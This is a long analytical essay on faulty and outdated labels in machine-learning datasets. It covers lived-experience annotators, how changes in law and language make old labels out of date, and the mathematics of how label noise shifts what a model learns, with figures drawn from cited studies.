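The possible effect on surgery is large but untested. The team simulated a rule that considers a knee for replacement if both pain and disease are severe. When the rule used the network's score instead of the grade to measure disease, with the same number of knees counted as severely diseased, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%. But the team didn't observe how surgeons decide, and no trial has shown that the additional patients would benefit from an operation.

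### Who counts as an expert

The knee study treated patients as the authority on their own pain. Annotation projects seldom give the people concerned that role. Fleisig and colleagues are sympathetic to perspectivism, the view that differences between annotators carry information. They cite Kapania and colleagues, who found that developers rarely recruit annotators for their lived experience and often can't tell a minority opinion from a mistake.

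According to Fleisig and colleagues, developers confuse two meanings of "bias". In statistics, annotators are biased if their answers differ systematically from the true value, and many projects use the average answer as the true value. In everyday speech, bias means prejudice. Suppose five people rate how threatening a phrase is from 1 to 5. Four outsiders see no threat and choose 1. The fifth belongs to the group the phrase targets, recognises a threat and chooses 5. The average is 1.8, so the only person who understood the phrase looks by far the most biased.

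This argument is convincing for phrases whose meaning outsiders don't know, but it is weaker as a general rule because the value of experience depends on the target. If the target is whether a post hurts the people it describes, their reactions are close to being the target itself. They can also explain what a post means when the target is whether it breaks a forum's written rule, but someone still has to apply the rule. Munir and colleagues cite a finding that annotators flag hate speech more often when it targets their own racial group. Those annotators may understand it better, or they may have a lower threshold for flagging it, and we can't tell which from the number of flags.

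Formal experts can also be wrong about the people they study. Munir and colleagues cite research in which academic and clinical experts often overestimated how much of a simplified text people with intellectual disabilities would understand. Testing those readers' comprehension directly gives a better label.

### What *The Consensus Trap* found and recommended

*The Consensus Trap*, the review by Munir and colleagues, makes treating experience as expertise a central part of its argument. The team began with 30,897 papers from seven conferences on AI, language technology and the design of computer systems. A keyword search reduced these to 3,043. Three reviewers screened titles and abstracts, which left 489, and reading the full texts left 346. The team grouped these by theme instead of pooling their results, so the review is better evidence of which problems researchers have described than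 of how large those problems are.

It found that projects tend to define expertise by professional certificates or broad demographic labels, and dismiss what disabled people or speakers of minority languages know about their own situation. It also found that annotators who fear losing their pay try to guess what the client wants. About 73% of the studies focused on Western or other rich countries, and 10% on poorer ones.

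Munir and colleagues recommend that annotators help write the guidelines, record their judgement calls and be free to refuse work without harming their ratings. They also want projects to collect people's accounts in their own words and to let experts from the community veto labels that a model has produced. Their review left out journals and work without peer review, and favoured English-language conferences. They acknowledge that it therefore under-represents the regional and practitioner literature, where community-led projects increasingly appear.

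### Whether people with direct experience label more accurately

The review also claims that people with direct lived experience are significantly more accurate than paid crowdworkers on specialised tasks. It cites Wallace, Massachi and colleagues (2025), *Towards Fair and Equitable Incentives to Motivate Paid and Unpaid Crowd Contributions*, which studied Drafty, a public table of computer science professors that anyone can edit, and didn't test lived experience. Over about six weeks in 2023, the researchers compared edits by the site's ordinary visitors with edits by 115 paid workers, and checked them by hand. The visitors were 1.9 times as accurate on hard-to-find information and 1.5 times as accurate on information that required expertise.

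The visitors probably did know more. In an optional survey, they rated their knowledge of computer science at an average of 3.8 out of 5, while the groups of paid workers averaged between 2.4 and 2.9. But the visitors could choose what to edit, whereas the paid workers had to add a whole new professor, with six pieces of information. Some of the difference may therefore come from the task. Wallace and colleagues provide good evidence that interested volunteers can do better than paid strangers, but their study has little to do with disability, poverty or abuse.

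*Comparing Generic and Community-Situated Crowdsourcing for Data Validation* (Rubya, Numainville and Yarosh, 2020), also cited in the review, is a closer test. It studied lists of Alcoholics Anonymous meetings. Newcomers need these lists, but local groups publish them in many formats, and outsiders often mistake other events for meetings. The study compared ordinary paid workers, paid workers who said they belonged to a twelve-step fellowship such as Alcoholics Anonymous, and unpaid volunteers from a large online recovery community.

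| | Ordinary paid workers | Paid workers who said they were members | Volunteers from the recovery community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in deciding whether a web page lists meetings | 56.4% | 60.5% | 72.1% |
| Accuracy in checking a meeting's details | 71.5% | 73.5% | 76.9% |
| Accuracy in spotting a meeting that the software missed | 79.8% | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| Cost per worker, including fees and advertising | $3.13 | $3.18 | $13.33 |
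| Time to recruit | About 1 week | 2 weeks | About 2 months |

The volunteers did much better than ordinary workers on the task that most required knowing what a meeting is. On the last task, which mostly required looking carefully, the differences could be due to chance. We would expect this pattern if inside knowledge helped. Rubya and colleagues also looked through some of the disputed pages and found events that only the members had correctly rejected, but they had no reliable labels for counting such cases.

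The groups differed in more than membership. The volunteers spent about 343 seconds deciding which pages listed meetings, compared with 238 for the ordinary workers. But the paid members took almost as long as the volunteers and were still 12 points less accurate, so time alone can't explain the result. Some of the paid members may have lied about being members, since the answers to the screening questions were easy to look up. The volunteers may also have cared more about helping newcomers.

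The volunteers also answered "not sure" for 9.5% of pages, compared with 2.1% for ordinary workers, and the accuracy figures leave those answers out. If every "not sure" counted as an error, the volunteers would score roughly 65% and the ordinary workers 55%. The advantage would shrink from 16 points to a still substantial 10 or so. "Not sure" answers are also useful, because a project can send those pages to someone else.

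### Ways to bring this knowledge in and what they cost

The most direct way is to use people's own reports as the label, as in the knee study. This suits targets that people can observe in themselves, such as pain or the reason they missed an appointment. The main drawback is that someone has to ask them at the time. The knee researchers could change the label only because an earlier study had collected patients' answers over four years, whereas a hospital that has only old X-rays can't find out how much pain those patients felt.

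When the target is the meaning of a text or picture, a project can hire people with the relevant experience as annotators. The recovery study suggests that this may cost several times as much and take weeks longer, although most of the cost was a $6,000 advertising fee that another project might avoid. Munir and colleagues report that about 60% of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone, on which most annotation tasks are unusable. A project that pays annotators only when they agree with the majority will discourage them from using the knowledge it hired them for.

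People with experience can also help write the guidelines that other annotators apply. The wording of these guidelines affects the labels. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which annotators were less likely to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code prohibited. People who have lived under a rule may be able to say which of these questions a project should ask. A few of them can improve thousands of labels this way, but annotators without that experience may still fail to recognise what the guidelines describe. The review by Munir and colleagues recommends joint guidelines but gives no figures for how much they improve labels.

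Joint guidelines also take time and require developers to give up some control. Fleisig and colleagues point out that researchers are under pressure to collect data quickly, but real participation means building relationships and letting people influence the project's purpose. Developers who only want a community to approve a finished label scheme will probably learn less.

### Errors, disagreement and burden

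Self-reports contain errors because people forget, pain varies from day to day, and patients may exaggerate if their answers decide who gets treatment. Random errors matter less than systematic ones because they create no pattern for a model to learn. The network's knee scores also helped predict later pain. Among patients who reported equal pain at the start, those whose score was one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits.

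Systematic errors are harder to rule out. If one group uses the pain scale differently from another, a model trained on their answers will learn that difference as though it were a difference in pain. Results from the network trained without Black patients suggest that differences in how people use the scale can't explain the whole racial gap, but they may explain some of it. A project can reduce the risk by comparing self-reports with other evidence, such as what people can do. Radiologists' grades have errors too, so the fair comparison is between the two labels, not between self-report and a perfect label.

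Developers often use demographic categories in place of experience because they are easy to record, but they are a poor substitute. Fleisig and colleagues cite one study in which gender, age, education and sexual orientation, taken separately, did little to predict how people labelled hate speech. Another found that race mattered but gender and education didn't. People's social media use and whether they considered toxic content a problem were better predictors. It therefore makes sense to recruit for the experience the task requires, for instance by asking whether someone has attended recovery meetings. Fleisig and colleagues still want projects to include people from different backgrounds, partly because these people should have a say even when they mostly agree with everyone else.

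People with the same experience also disagree. Munir and colleagues report that disagreement about what counts as hate speech can reach 71% in conflict zones, and they argue that only discussion among local experts can resolve it. Because one member can't speak for a group, a project should ask several people for their reasons as well as their answers. Some disagreements will remain, and the project will have to choose between a majority vote and its alternatives, but the opinions it has collected will be informed.

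The most serious objection is that asking people to describe or label harm can make them relive it. Fleisig and colleagues warn that this work can unduly burden minority groups, especially if the resulting system doesn't serve them any better. Detailed answers can also reveal who gave them. As partial remedies, the researchers suggest stronger privacy protection, community ownership of the data and methods that learn from less data.

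Projects can also ask less of the people they involve. The volunteers in the recovery study used what they knew about meetings without having to disclose anything about their own drinking. Many labels also don't depend much on who gives them. Munir and colleagues cite a study in which changing the make-up of a panel of annotators changed only 14% of decisions about toxic comments. If that figure is typical, a project could run a small trial to find the kinds of comment on which experience matters and ask the people affected to label only those.

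## Checking whether laws, words and norms have changed since the labels were made

A label that was right when someone assigned it can be wrong for the people who use it ten years later, because parliaments amend laws, words pick up new meanings, and people come to judge the same behaviour differently. Recruiting better annotators doesn't prevent these norm changes, and users can't detect them from an undated column of labels.

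### Four kinds of change and how to test for them

An amendment to a rule is the easiest change to find. Until the end of 2024, a German tenant had to send a signed letter to object to a landlord's notice, but since January 2025 an email has been enough. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) builds 312 questions on German law around changes like this one. Checking a label means comparing the rule's text on the date of the case with today's text, and asking someone who knows the law whether the difference would change the answer.

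A word's meaning can change without notice after a dataset is labelled. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", which once meant ham and is now also a political insult. Before the change, an annotator had no reason to mark a comment as abusive for containing the word. A team can test for such changes by mixing old and new comments that use a word, hiding the dates, and asking people which meaning the word has in each. If the insulting meaning appears only in recent comments, older labels are a poor guide to how to treat the word now.

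Institutions also rename or drop categories. The New York Times, for example, used to file articles under the subject "blacks", which now sounds dated and demeaning. Comparing an old list of categories with a new one shows which names have changed, but not whether the definitions have. To check the definitions, someone has to relabel a sample of old items under the new ones. If the items are still grouped the same way, the old labels only need to be renamed.

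Sometimes people come to judge the same conduct differently. Jung, Yoon and Cho (2026), in *CALRK-Bench*, report that South Korean courts were once reluctant to treat forced sex between spouses as rape. A later ruling held that it is rape if the husband's violence or threats made resistance impossible or extremely difficult. The test for such a change is to collect cases with similar facts, put them in date order and look for the point where the outcomes change. Jung and colleagues did this for several legal issues, starting from 569 rulings. They used GPT-5 for a first pass and checked the results by hand, which left 52 rulings from before a change and 48 from after one. Comparing versions of a statute would have missed some of these changes, because a court can start to interpret the same words differently.

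### How often Thai court decisions cite law that has changed

The best evidence on how quickly amendments to the law accumulate comes from Thailand. In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) examined 156,650 decisions by four courts, the oldest from 1935. They compared the text of each cited section of law on the day of the decision with its text on 1 September 2026. In 50.7% of the decisions, at least one cited section had changed or no longer existed. The figure was 67.1% for the Supreme Court and 42.6% for the administrative courts. Even among decisions from the 2010s, half had a cited section rewritten within five years.

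The audit counts a decision if even one word has changed in any section it cites, so half of the cases wouldn't necessarily end differently today. But the audit compares only the texts of laws, so it misses cases in which a court has changed its reading of an unchanged text.

In one case, a woman who had paid into Thailand's Social Security Fund died without a husband, children, living parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed the old-age lump sum. A labour court held that the money passed to the sister under ordinary inheritance law. In 2014 the Supreme Court disagreed, because the Social Security Act did not include siblings among the relatives who could receive the money. A 2015 amendment added them. A model given the earlier text reaches the Supreme Court's answer, but with today's text the same model answers that the sister is first in line, which would be right for a death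 this year and is wrong for this case.

To measure the effect, Akarajaradwong and colleagues turned decisions from three of the courts into 1,670 test items and stored both versions of every cited section. Thirteen open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained weights, answered each item twice, once given the text in force on the decision date and once given the current text. Three other language models graded the answers from 0 to 10, using the marking scheme for Thai bar examinations.

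| What had happened to the cited law | Items | Points lost by reading the current text |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 487 | 0.01 |
| Amended | 759 | 0.25 |
| Amended, wording only | 331 | 0.00 |
| Amended, rule changed | 428 | 0.45 |
| Repealed | 424 | 0.79 |

Without the right text, models lost more in their reasoning than in their verdicts. On repealed law, 58.4% of answers agreed with the court with the right text and 53.9% without it. On amended law, the difference was only 1.6 percentage points. Stronger models generally lost more, up to 1.35 points on repealed law, probably because they rely more on the text they are given.

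The contrast between rule changes and wording changes is partly built in, because someone first had to judge whether each amendment changed the rule that determined the answer to the question. The paper describes that work as manual in one place and as a judge's in another, so we can't tell how much of it people checked. The experiment also shows that the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. In 1999 an amendment to the Bankruptcy Act replaced the phrase "the two preceding sections" with "Section 115", which took away a buyer's protection. A rewrite of the rule on dividing property after a divorce, from "the man and the woman" to "each spouse", left the equal split as it was. Someone therefore still has to read the changes, even though a program can find every text that has changed.

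#### Why benchmarks miss this

Many legal benchmarks check whether a model cites the same sections as the court, so a model that cites the right section but reads the wrong version of it gets full credit for the citation. On the items where the rule had changed, the citation score fell by 0.04, and Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that it doesn't reflect the loss. That conclusion is too strong, because the score runs from 0 to 1 and a fall of 0.04 is about as large a share of its scale as 0.45 points out of 10.

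The researchers also checked 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions. In 44 of them, the correct answers cite statutes at least in part, but only 10 give a date for every item and 9 record which version of the statute applies. None of them tests whether a model used the right version. The researchers' own earlier benchmark, NitiBench, has the same problem. They built it on the law as it stood in 2024, and two years later 2.3% of the citations in its main part were out of date, including one on the minimum age for marriage.

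### Ukrainian judgments across three periods

Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave their models the law to read, but a model trained on past judgments learns the rules and habits that applied when judges wrote them. In *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Ovcharov (2026) tested how well such models predict decisions from another period. He divided about 428,000 Ukrainian civil and commercial decisions at Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 and its full-scale invasion in 2022. The models predicted from the facts of a case whether the court had granted the claim, granted part of it or dismissed it.

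The table shows macro-F1 scores for XLM-R Base, one of four language models. For each outcome, F1 combines the share of the model's predictions of that outcome that are right with the share of the real cases that it finds. Macro-F1 is the average F1 over the three outcomes, and 100 is perfect.

| Trained on | Tested on 2008–2013 | Tested on 2014–2021 | Tested on 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2013 | 67.2 | 55.2 | 46.9 |
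| 2014–2021 | 69.2 | 64.1 | 48.4 |
| 2022–2026 | 69.3 | 65.6 | 60.3 |

Ovcharov emphasises the top row, where the score of the model trained on the oldest cases falls by 20.3 points when it is tested on the newest. Part of that drop occurs because the newest cases are harder for every model, including the one trained on them. Comparing models within the last column is fairer. On the 2022–2026 cases, the model trained on the oldest cases scores 13.4 points lower than the model trained on cases from the same period. The other 6.9 points of the drop reflect harder cases.

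The model trained on the newest cases, however, did as well on the oldest cases as the model trained on them. Ovcharov attributes this to the way legal language mostly accumulates. Recent judgments still refer to older laws, while judgments from 2010 contain nothing about martial law. This explanation fits the finding that dismissals became much harder to predict, since the war introduced new grounds for them.

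Retraining on recent cases fixed most of the problem, as long as the training followed chronological order. When Ovcharov trained the model on the three periods from oldest to newest, its score on the newest cases rose from 43.2 to 59.7, and its score on the oldest cases improved too. When trained from newest to oldest, the model lost 14.3 points on the newest cases. Each result comes from only one or two runs.

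The study is good evidence that old training data can do serious harm, but weaker evidence of how much harm to expect elsewhere, because few countries' courts go through an invasion. The labels are also a concern, because Ovcharov extracted the outcomes by searching the rulings for set phrases. If judges changed their phrasing during the war, the labels would contain more errors in some periods than in others, and part of the apparent change in the law would be a change in those errors. An earlier check of the method covered 273 documents. Even if the labels are right, a falling score doesn't show whether the law, the vocabulary or the mix of cases has changed.

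### Korean rulings from before and after a change

Jung and colleagues tested whether language models can work out which norm applies. Each of the 100 questions summarised a ruling and described an earlier or later change in the law. The model had to choose when the act and the trial must have taken place for a court to reach a similar conclusion. With four options, guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Correct when the old norm applies | Correct when the new norm applies |
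|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5% | 60% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 49% | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low reasoning | 72% | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 62% |

A preference for new law may not fully explain the gap, because the two kinds of question are not equally hard. When the new norm applies, the model often only has to see that the events came after the change, but when the old norm applies, it may have to combine the date of the act, the date of the trial and the type of change. GPT-5 improved from 5% to 49% with more reasoning, which suggests that much of its difficulty was in working through the dates. These models are no longer the latest, so the exact figures matter less than the gap.

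The main lesson for dataset builders is that each case needs more than one date. In one of the questions, a court had convicted a doctor of performing an abortion but suspended the sentence. The Constitutional Court later found the abortion provisions incompatible with the constitution, and they lost their effect retroactively. Jung and colleagues note that when the act came before such a decision and the trial came after it, a court may dismiss the prosecution instead of convicting or acquitting. A dataset that stores only the date of each case's ruling can't distinguish these cases from ordinary ones.

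### A news classifier that inherited an old subject label

Unlike amendments to laws, changes in words and norms aren't published with dates, and a model can keep applying an outdated standard without its users noticing. In *Impacts of Racial Bias in Historical Training Data for News AI*, Bhargava, Jespersen and colleagues (2025) report that a tool they used in journalism research to assign subjects to news articles had "blacks" as one of its subjects. The tool had learned this label from an archive of New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007, in which staff had applied it to 22,332 articles, or 1.2% of the total.

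To find out which words affected the label's score, the researchers used LIME, a method that makes small changes to a text and records how the prediction changes. They applied it to 20 articles from each of four collections, two from the archive and two from 2023. Words such as "racial", "racism", "Hispanic", "minorities" and "women" raised the score, but terms for Asian Americans, Jewish people and LGBTQ people were not among the most influential. The researchers also read the 25 highest-scoring articles in each collection. Many of those from the archive articles that carried the label, and from recent national news, were about police, juries and lawsuits. The model had learned how one newspaper used to write about Black Americans, and among articles that scored high enough for the tool to show the label, those from news outlets serving Black communities scored lower than those in the other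 collections.

The tool also failed to show the label on some recent articles. The label's score runs from 0 to 1, and the tool displayed the label only when the score was above 0.2. Of two articles about hostility towards Asian Americans during the pandemic, one scored 0.04 and the other 0.35, mainly because the second contained the word "racism". Three of four articles about Black Lives Matter scored between 0.65 and 0.77. The fourth scored 0.02 because it mostly used the abbreviation "BLM", and the archive predates that use of the abbreviation. Bhargava and colleagues picked these articles by hand, so the examples show how the tool fails but can't be used to estimate how often.

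Renaming the label "Black Americans" would make the tool look more modern but wouldn't change its scores. The newsroom would first have to decide what the subject should cover now, then have people label recent articles by that definition and retrain the model. It should also look for subjects that the old model left out. For example, the archive had labels for Asian-related subjects, but none were among the 600 labels the model learned because too few articles carried them.

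### Disability terms and the problem of an unstated standard

A team that relabels old material has to tell its annotators whose standards to use. *An Annotation Protocol for Diachronic Evaluation of Semantic Drift in Disability Sources* (Jain, Di Bonaventura and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard this is. Twelve annotators, in groups of three, judged how offensive each use of "abnormal", "blind", "cripple" or "demented" was in passages from historical documents, mostly from the 1860s to the 1980s.

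In a pilot, annotators had only two main options, derogatory or not, and found them too crude. "Demented", for example, often appeared as a medical classification that would now be stigmatising. The team switched to a five-point scale, from neutral to dehumanising. Agreement was still poor, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 for "blind" and −0.12, slightly worse than chance, for "cripple".

One passage described how "so-called 'cripples'" lived in a separate wing of an institution. One annotator called the word mildly pejorative because it stigmatises people. Another called it neutral because it reflected the norms of its time. A third took a position in between, calling it outdated but not hostile. All three had understood the sentence, but the scale mixes two standards. Its first point is for terms that are acceptable today, and its second is for terms that people used to accept but now consider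 outdated. Higher points depend partly on what the writer intended.

I would ask annotators separately whether the term was insulting by the standards of its time and whether it would be insulting now. They would still disagree about some passages, but the team could see whether they disagreed about the past or the present. Historians could help with the first question. For the second, Jain and colleagues recommend involving people with lived experience of disability, whose preferences also differ. Some activists, for example, have reclaimed "cripple".

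### What was correct then and what is correct now

A dated label records what was correct under the norms of its time. It also shows what is correct now, but only if someone has checked that those norms haven't changed.

The older answer is the right one for judging past events. Prior and colleagues describe a German police officer who stopped a driver in March 2017 and unlawfully ordered a blood test without asking a judge, although one was available. In August 2017 a new rule allowed the police to order such tests themselves for certain traffic offences. A lawyer reviewing the case today still needs the rule from March 2017, as does a researcher checking whether the police followed the law or a developer scoring a model against old rulings.

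A model should give the current answer when it advises people on what to do next, moderates new comments or files new articles. A police officer who consults a model today needs the current rule, and a moderator needs to know what "gammon" means to people who read it now.

The answer someone needs to a legal question usually depends on the date of the events, not the date of the question. In Prior and colleagues' tests, models working from memory did badly on legal changes made after their training data ended. Web search helped unevenly and often led them to apply new law to old cases. Extracting the date of the facts first, then searching only the law in force on that date, helped on every type of question.

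### Whether an old label was wrong or followed another standard

Suppose a dataset contains an old ruling that a husband who forced his wife to have sex had not committed rape, and labels the case "no offence". People disagree about whether this label is a fault and, if so, what kind.

Some would say that the label was always wrong, because the wife suffered the same harm whatever the judges thought, and the court failed to recognise it. On this view, the error is a case of label bias because it affects married women in particular. The team should correct the label and give credit to a model whose output differs from the old one.

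Others would say that the label correctly applied the standard of its time, even though today's standard gives a different one. On this view, the team should keep the old label unchanged, record its date and add a second label under the current standard. Whether a model's answer is right then depends on which standard the question refers to.

I think the answer depends on the target. If the target is what the court ruled, the label is right on either view. If it is whether someone was harmed, the first view is much more convincing, because harm doesn't depend on what judges believed. If it is whether a word was polite, the second view makes more sense, because politeness depends largely on convention. A doctor who wrote "cripple" in a report in 1910 may have been using the ordinary word.

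Sometimes the law itself determines whether a change applies to earlier cases. When the Korean abortion provisions lost their effect retroactively, some earlier convictions became open to correction. The German change to tenants' letters was not retroactive, so an objection emailed in 2023 is still invalid.

The two views also recommend much of the same work. Both require new labels before anyone uses the data to make decisions today, because accuracy by the standards of 1970 doesn't justify a system that affects people now. Both also support keeping the original labels. People who think past generations made moral mistakes should expect their own to be making some, and a team that overwrites old labels can't undo its corrections later. The views differ mainly over training. Someone who considers the old labels wrong will leave them out, while someone who considers them correct for their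 time can keep them and give the model the date as an input.

### Dating labels and splitting the data by time

The first step is to date every label. For a court case, this means recording the dates of the events and the ruling. For an annotation, it means recording when someone assigned it and which version of the guidelines they used. If only the year is known, it is still worth storing.

Next, the team should store the version of the rule behind each label. NitiBench+ is a good example: for each section of law that a court relied on, it records the dates that version was in force, links to the current version, and marks the section as unchanged, amended or repealed. When parliament passes a new act, a program can then list the labels that need checking. The archive should also keep repealed rules. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues let their models search the law as it stood on the decision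 date instead of today's law, scores rose by 0.11 points on amended law and 0.47 on repealed law.

A record of versions that has gaps can make a checker miss outdated citations. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with 48 internet standards that newer ones had replaced. They asked language models to check answers that cited the old standards, and removed half of the replacements from the record. For the 24 standards with a missing entry, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the outdated citations when it saw only the titles, dates and summaries of the old and new documents. When it also saw a record that listed the old standard as still in force, it caught one. The other three models also did worse with the faulty record. Changing the entry to "no replacement recorded", which was true, didn't help. Presenting the record as an unverified note restored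 most of the catches for three of the four models, but also brought back false alarms. It is therefore safer for a checker to read the documents as well as the record.

Shah and colleagues also used a simple control that any team can copy. They gave the checker the same answer twice, dated once before the replacement and once after it. A checker that flags both versions is reacting to the document's age, not comparing dates.

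The third step is to split the data by time, training on older cases and testing on the newest ones. A random split puts cases from every year into both sets, so it doesn't show how a model will do on cases that come after its training data. Developers should also train a second model on recent cases and compare the two on the same test set, as in the last column of the Ukrainian table. Otherwise they may attribute a lower score to outdated labels when the newer cases are just harder.

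Scores for separate years need similar care. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. The F1 of the best model, GPT-4o, fell from 0.76 to 0.60 for hateful posts, and the researchers suggest that models rely too much on older meanings of words. But the mix of posts also changed. One weak model scored zero on hateful posts in every year, apparently because it labelled almost everything harmless. Its scores imply that the share of hateful posts fell from about 50% to 29%. That shift would have lowered GPT-4o's F1 to about 0.63 even if its error rates had stayed the same, because false alarms lower F1 more when hateful posts are rarer. Most of the fall is therefore weak evidence of changing language. A team can avoid this confusion by reporting, for each year, the share of hateful posts the model catches and the share of harmless posts it wrongly flags.

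The same study compared the models' rankings on these yearly scores with their rankings on four undated benchmarks. The correlations were slightly negative, between −0.15 and −0.28, but with so few models the true correlations could easily be zero or weakly positive. The study found no evidence that models that score well on undated benchmarks also score well over time.

Finally, the team has to set a review date, and NitiBench offers a rough starting point. If 2.3% of citations go out of date in two years and the rate stays the same, a team that can tolerate 5% can wait a little over four years before reviewing its labels. Amendments tend to come in bursts, though, so the team should also name events that bring the review forward, such as a new act, a reversal by the highest court or a new edition of a newsroom's style guide. At each review, people should relabel a random sample by current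 standards without seeing the old labels. Where the new and old labels differ, they should keep the old one and add the new one with its date.

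## Working out what a model learns from faulty labels

Even a team that dates its labels and reviews them on schedule will train on some wrong ones. The harm they do depends heavily on which cases are mislabeled, and often less on how many.

### The basic formula

Suppose 1,000 people have identical files and 400 of them will commit a crime. The police miss half of those 400 and wrongly arrest 5% of the other 600, so 230 people get an arrest label. A model with enough data and flexibility to match the share of positive labels among similar cases will give everyone with this file a score of 23%, although 40% of them will commit a crime.

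For people with file $x$, let $p(x)$ be the true rate, $b(x)$ the share of positives that the labels miss, and $a(x)$ the share of negatives that they wrongly mark as positive. The model then learns the score

$$q(x) = \bigl(1-b(x)\bigr)\,p(x) + a(x)\,\bigl(1-p(x)\bigr).$$

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves this and derives its consequences. The equation is the same one developers can use to correct errors in a recorded outcome, except that the error rates can now differ from case to case. Developers rarely know those rates, so it matters what a model still gets right without correction.

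### When errors average out

If $a$ and $b$ are the same for everyone, the formula becomes a straight line:

$$q(x) = a + (1-a-b)\,p(x).$$

When $a+b$ is less than 1, people with a higher true rate get a higher score, so the ranking stays the same. When $a+b$ equals 1, everyone gets the same score, and above 1 the order reverses. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for models that rank documents for a search query, but offers no guarantee if the error rate can vary freely from query to query.

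The scores themselves do change. With $a=b=0.2$, true rates of 0% and 100% become 20% and 80%. A true rate of 50% stays the same, so yes-or-no decisions at that cut-off are unaffected, but other cut-offs have to move. Moderators who want to remove any comment with more than a 25% chance of being toxic would have to set the cut-off at 35%. If they left it at 25%, they would remove any comment with a true chance above about 8%. When all the errors run in one direction, even the 50% cut-off fails. If the police miss half of all offenders and arrest no one innocent, no score can exceed 50%, so a model that flags only scores above 50% will flag nobody.

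A model can also be more accurate than its labels. Suppose every comment on a forum either clearly breaks the rules or clearly doesn't, and annotators mislabel a random 20% of them. About 80% of the comments of each kind will still have the correct label, so a model that predicts the more common label for each kind can be right every time.

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, tested an extreme case with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Each image appeared once with its correct label and 100 times with a random one, so the right digit got about 11 of its 101 labels and every other digit about 10. A neural network trained on these labels still classified 91% of new digits correctly. The network needed more data as the proportion of random labels rose. To reach 90% accuracy, it needed 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random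 labels for every correct one, and 10,000 when there were 50. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, later proved that some networks approach the best possible accuracy as the amount of data grows, provided that the errors are random and the right label remains more common than any other.

With little data, a model may memorise the errors. In an experiment in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a strong model learned from labels that a weaker model had produced. With 75 examples, it fitted the labels perfectly but did only about as well as the weaker model on new cases, where it was almost perfect after training on 20,000.

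Real projects usually have fewer than 100 labels per image, and their errors are not purely random. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, tested a model that answers questions such as which department should handle a message. They corrupted some of the labels in its 2,818 training examples and scored it on clean ones. Without added errors, the model was right 86.9% of the time. Replacing 20% of the labels at random lowered its accuracy by 3.4 points. Replacing 40% lowered it by 8.7 points, to about 78%, which is well above the 60% of training labels that were still right.

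Patterned errors did more damage. When Khan and Misri replaced 20% of the labels with the option that models most often confused with the right one, accuracy fell by 7.4 points to about 79.5%, no more accurate than the labels themselves. Errors that follow a pattern don't cancel out as easily. Each figure comes from a single run, and the researchers may have exaggerated the damage by using the test items to identify the confusable options. But real mistakes probably follow such patterns. When a second language model disagreed with the test labels on multiple-choice questions, it chose the confusable option in 16 of 33 cases.

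Rolnick and colleagues found that patterned errors did little extra harm as long as the right digit remained the most common label. The results probably differ because few digits are ambiguous, whereas a customer's message can plausibly belong to two departments. A modest bias in the labels towards one department can then change the model's answer.

### When errors change the ranking

The ranking can go wrong when $a$ or $b$ depends on the case. Suppose nobody gets a positive label by mistake, so $a=0$, but the police record some people's crimes more often than others'.

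| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 40% | 30% |
| Share of events recorded | 50% | 80% |
| Score the model learns | 20% | 24% |

The second person is less likely to offend but gets the higher score. More data won't help, because the scores of 20% and 24% already match the rates in the labels. With equal numbers of both kinds of people, only 13% of the labels are wrong, far fewer than the 40% that Khan and Misri's model largely overcame.

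With $a=0$, the order reverses whenever the recording rates differ by a larger factor than the true rates. Here the recording rates differ by a factor of 1.6 (80% against 50%) and the true rates by only 1.33 (40% against 30%). The arrest rate for simple assaults is just over twice as high in and around Nashville as in Memphis. If a model's inputs distinguish the two places, someone in Memphis would get the higher score only if they were more than twice as likely to commit an assault as someone in the Nashville area.

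Some errors that depend on the case are less harmful. If, for every kind of case, mistakes are equally likely in both directions and happen less than half the time, yes-or-no answers at the 50% cut-off remain correct, but the ranking may be wrong. Suppose one comment has a 90% chance of being toxic and annotators mislabel 40% of comments like it, while another has a 70% chance and an error rate of 5%. Their scores are 58% and 68%, so both are still above 50%, but the comment more likely to be toxic ranks lower.

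Menon and colleagues also prove that these two-way errors leave the ranking unchanged if they are most common on close calls and become rarer as cases get clearer. Careful annotators probably make roughly this kind of error. In one experiment, they flipped 39% of the labels on images of sixes and sevens, mostly on the digits that were hardest to tell apart. An ordinary linear model trained on these labels still classified 83% of new digits correctly.

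Labels that language models produce are a harder case, because a language model is likely to make the same mistake on every similar text. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) had language models mark the names of people, places and other things in four collections of text, then trained smaller models on those labels. On one collection, the language model had an F1 score of 66.2 out of 100. The smaller model scored 65.5 when trained on the language model's labels and 82.0 when trained on clean labels. On all four collections, the smaller model scored within about 3 points of the language model and 9 to 17 points below its own score with clean labels.

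The researchers then had the small model ignore labels that differed from its predictions and looked unreliable, using separate rules for different types of error. This raised a collection's average F1 by at most about 2 points, recovering only a small part of the loss.

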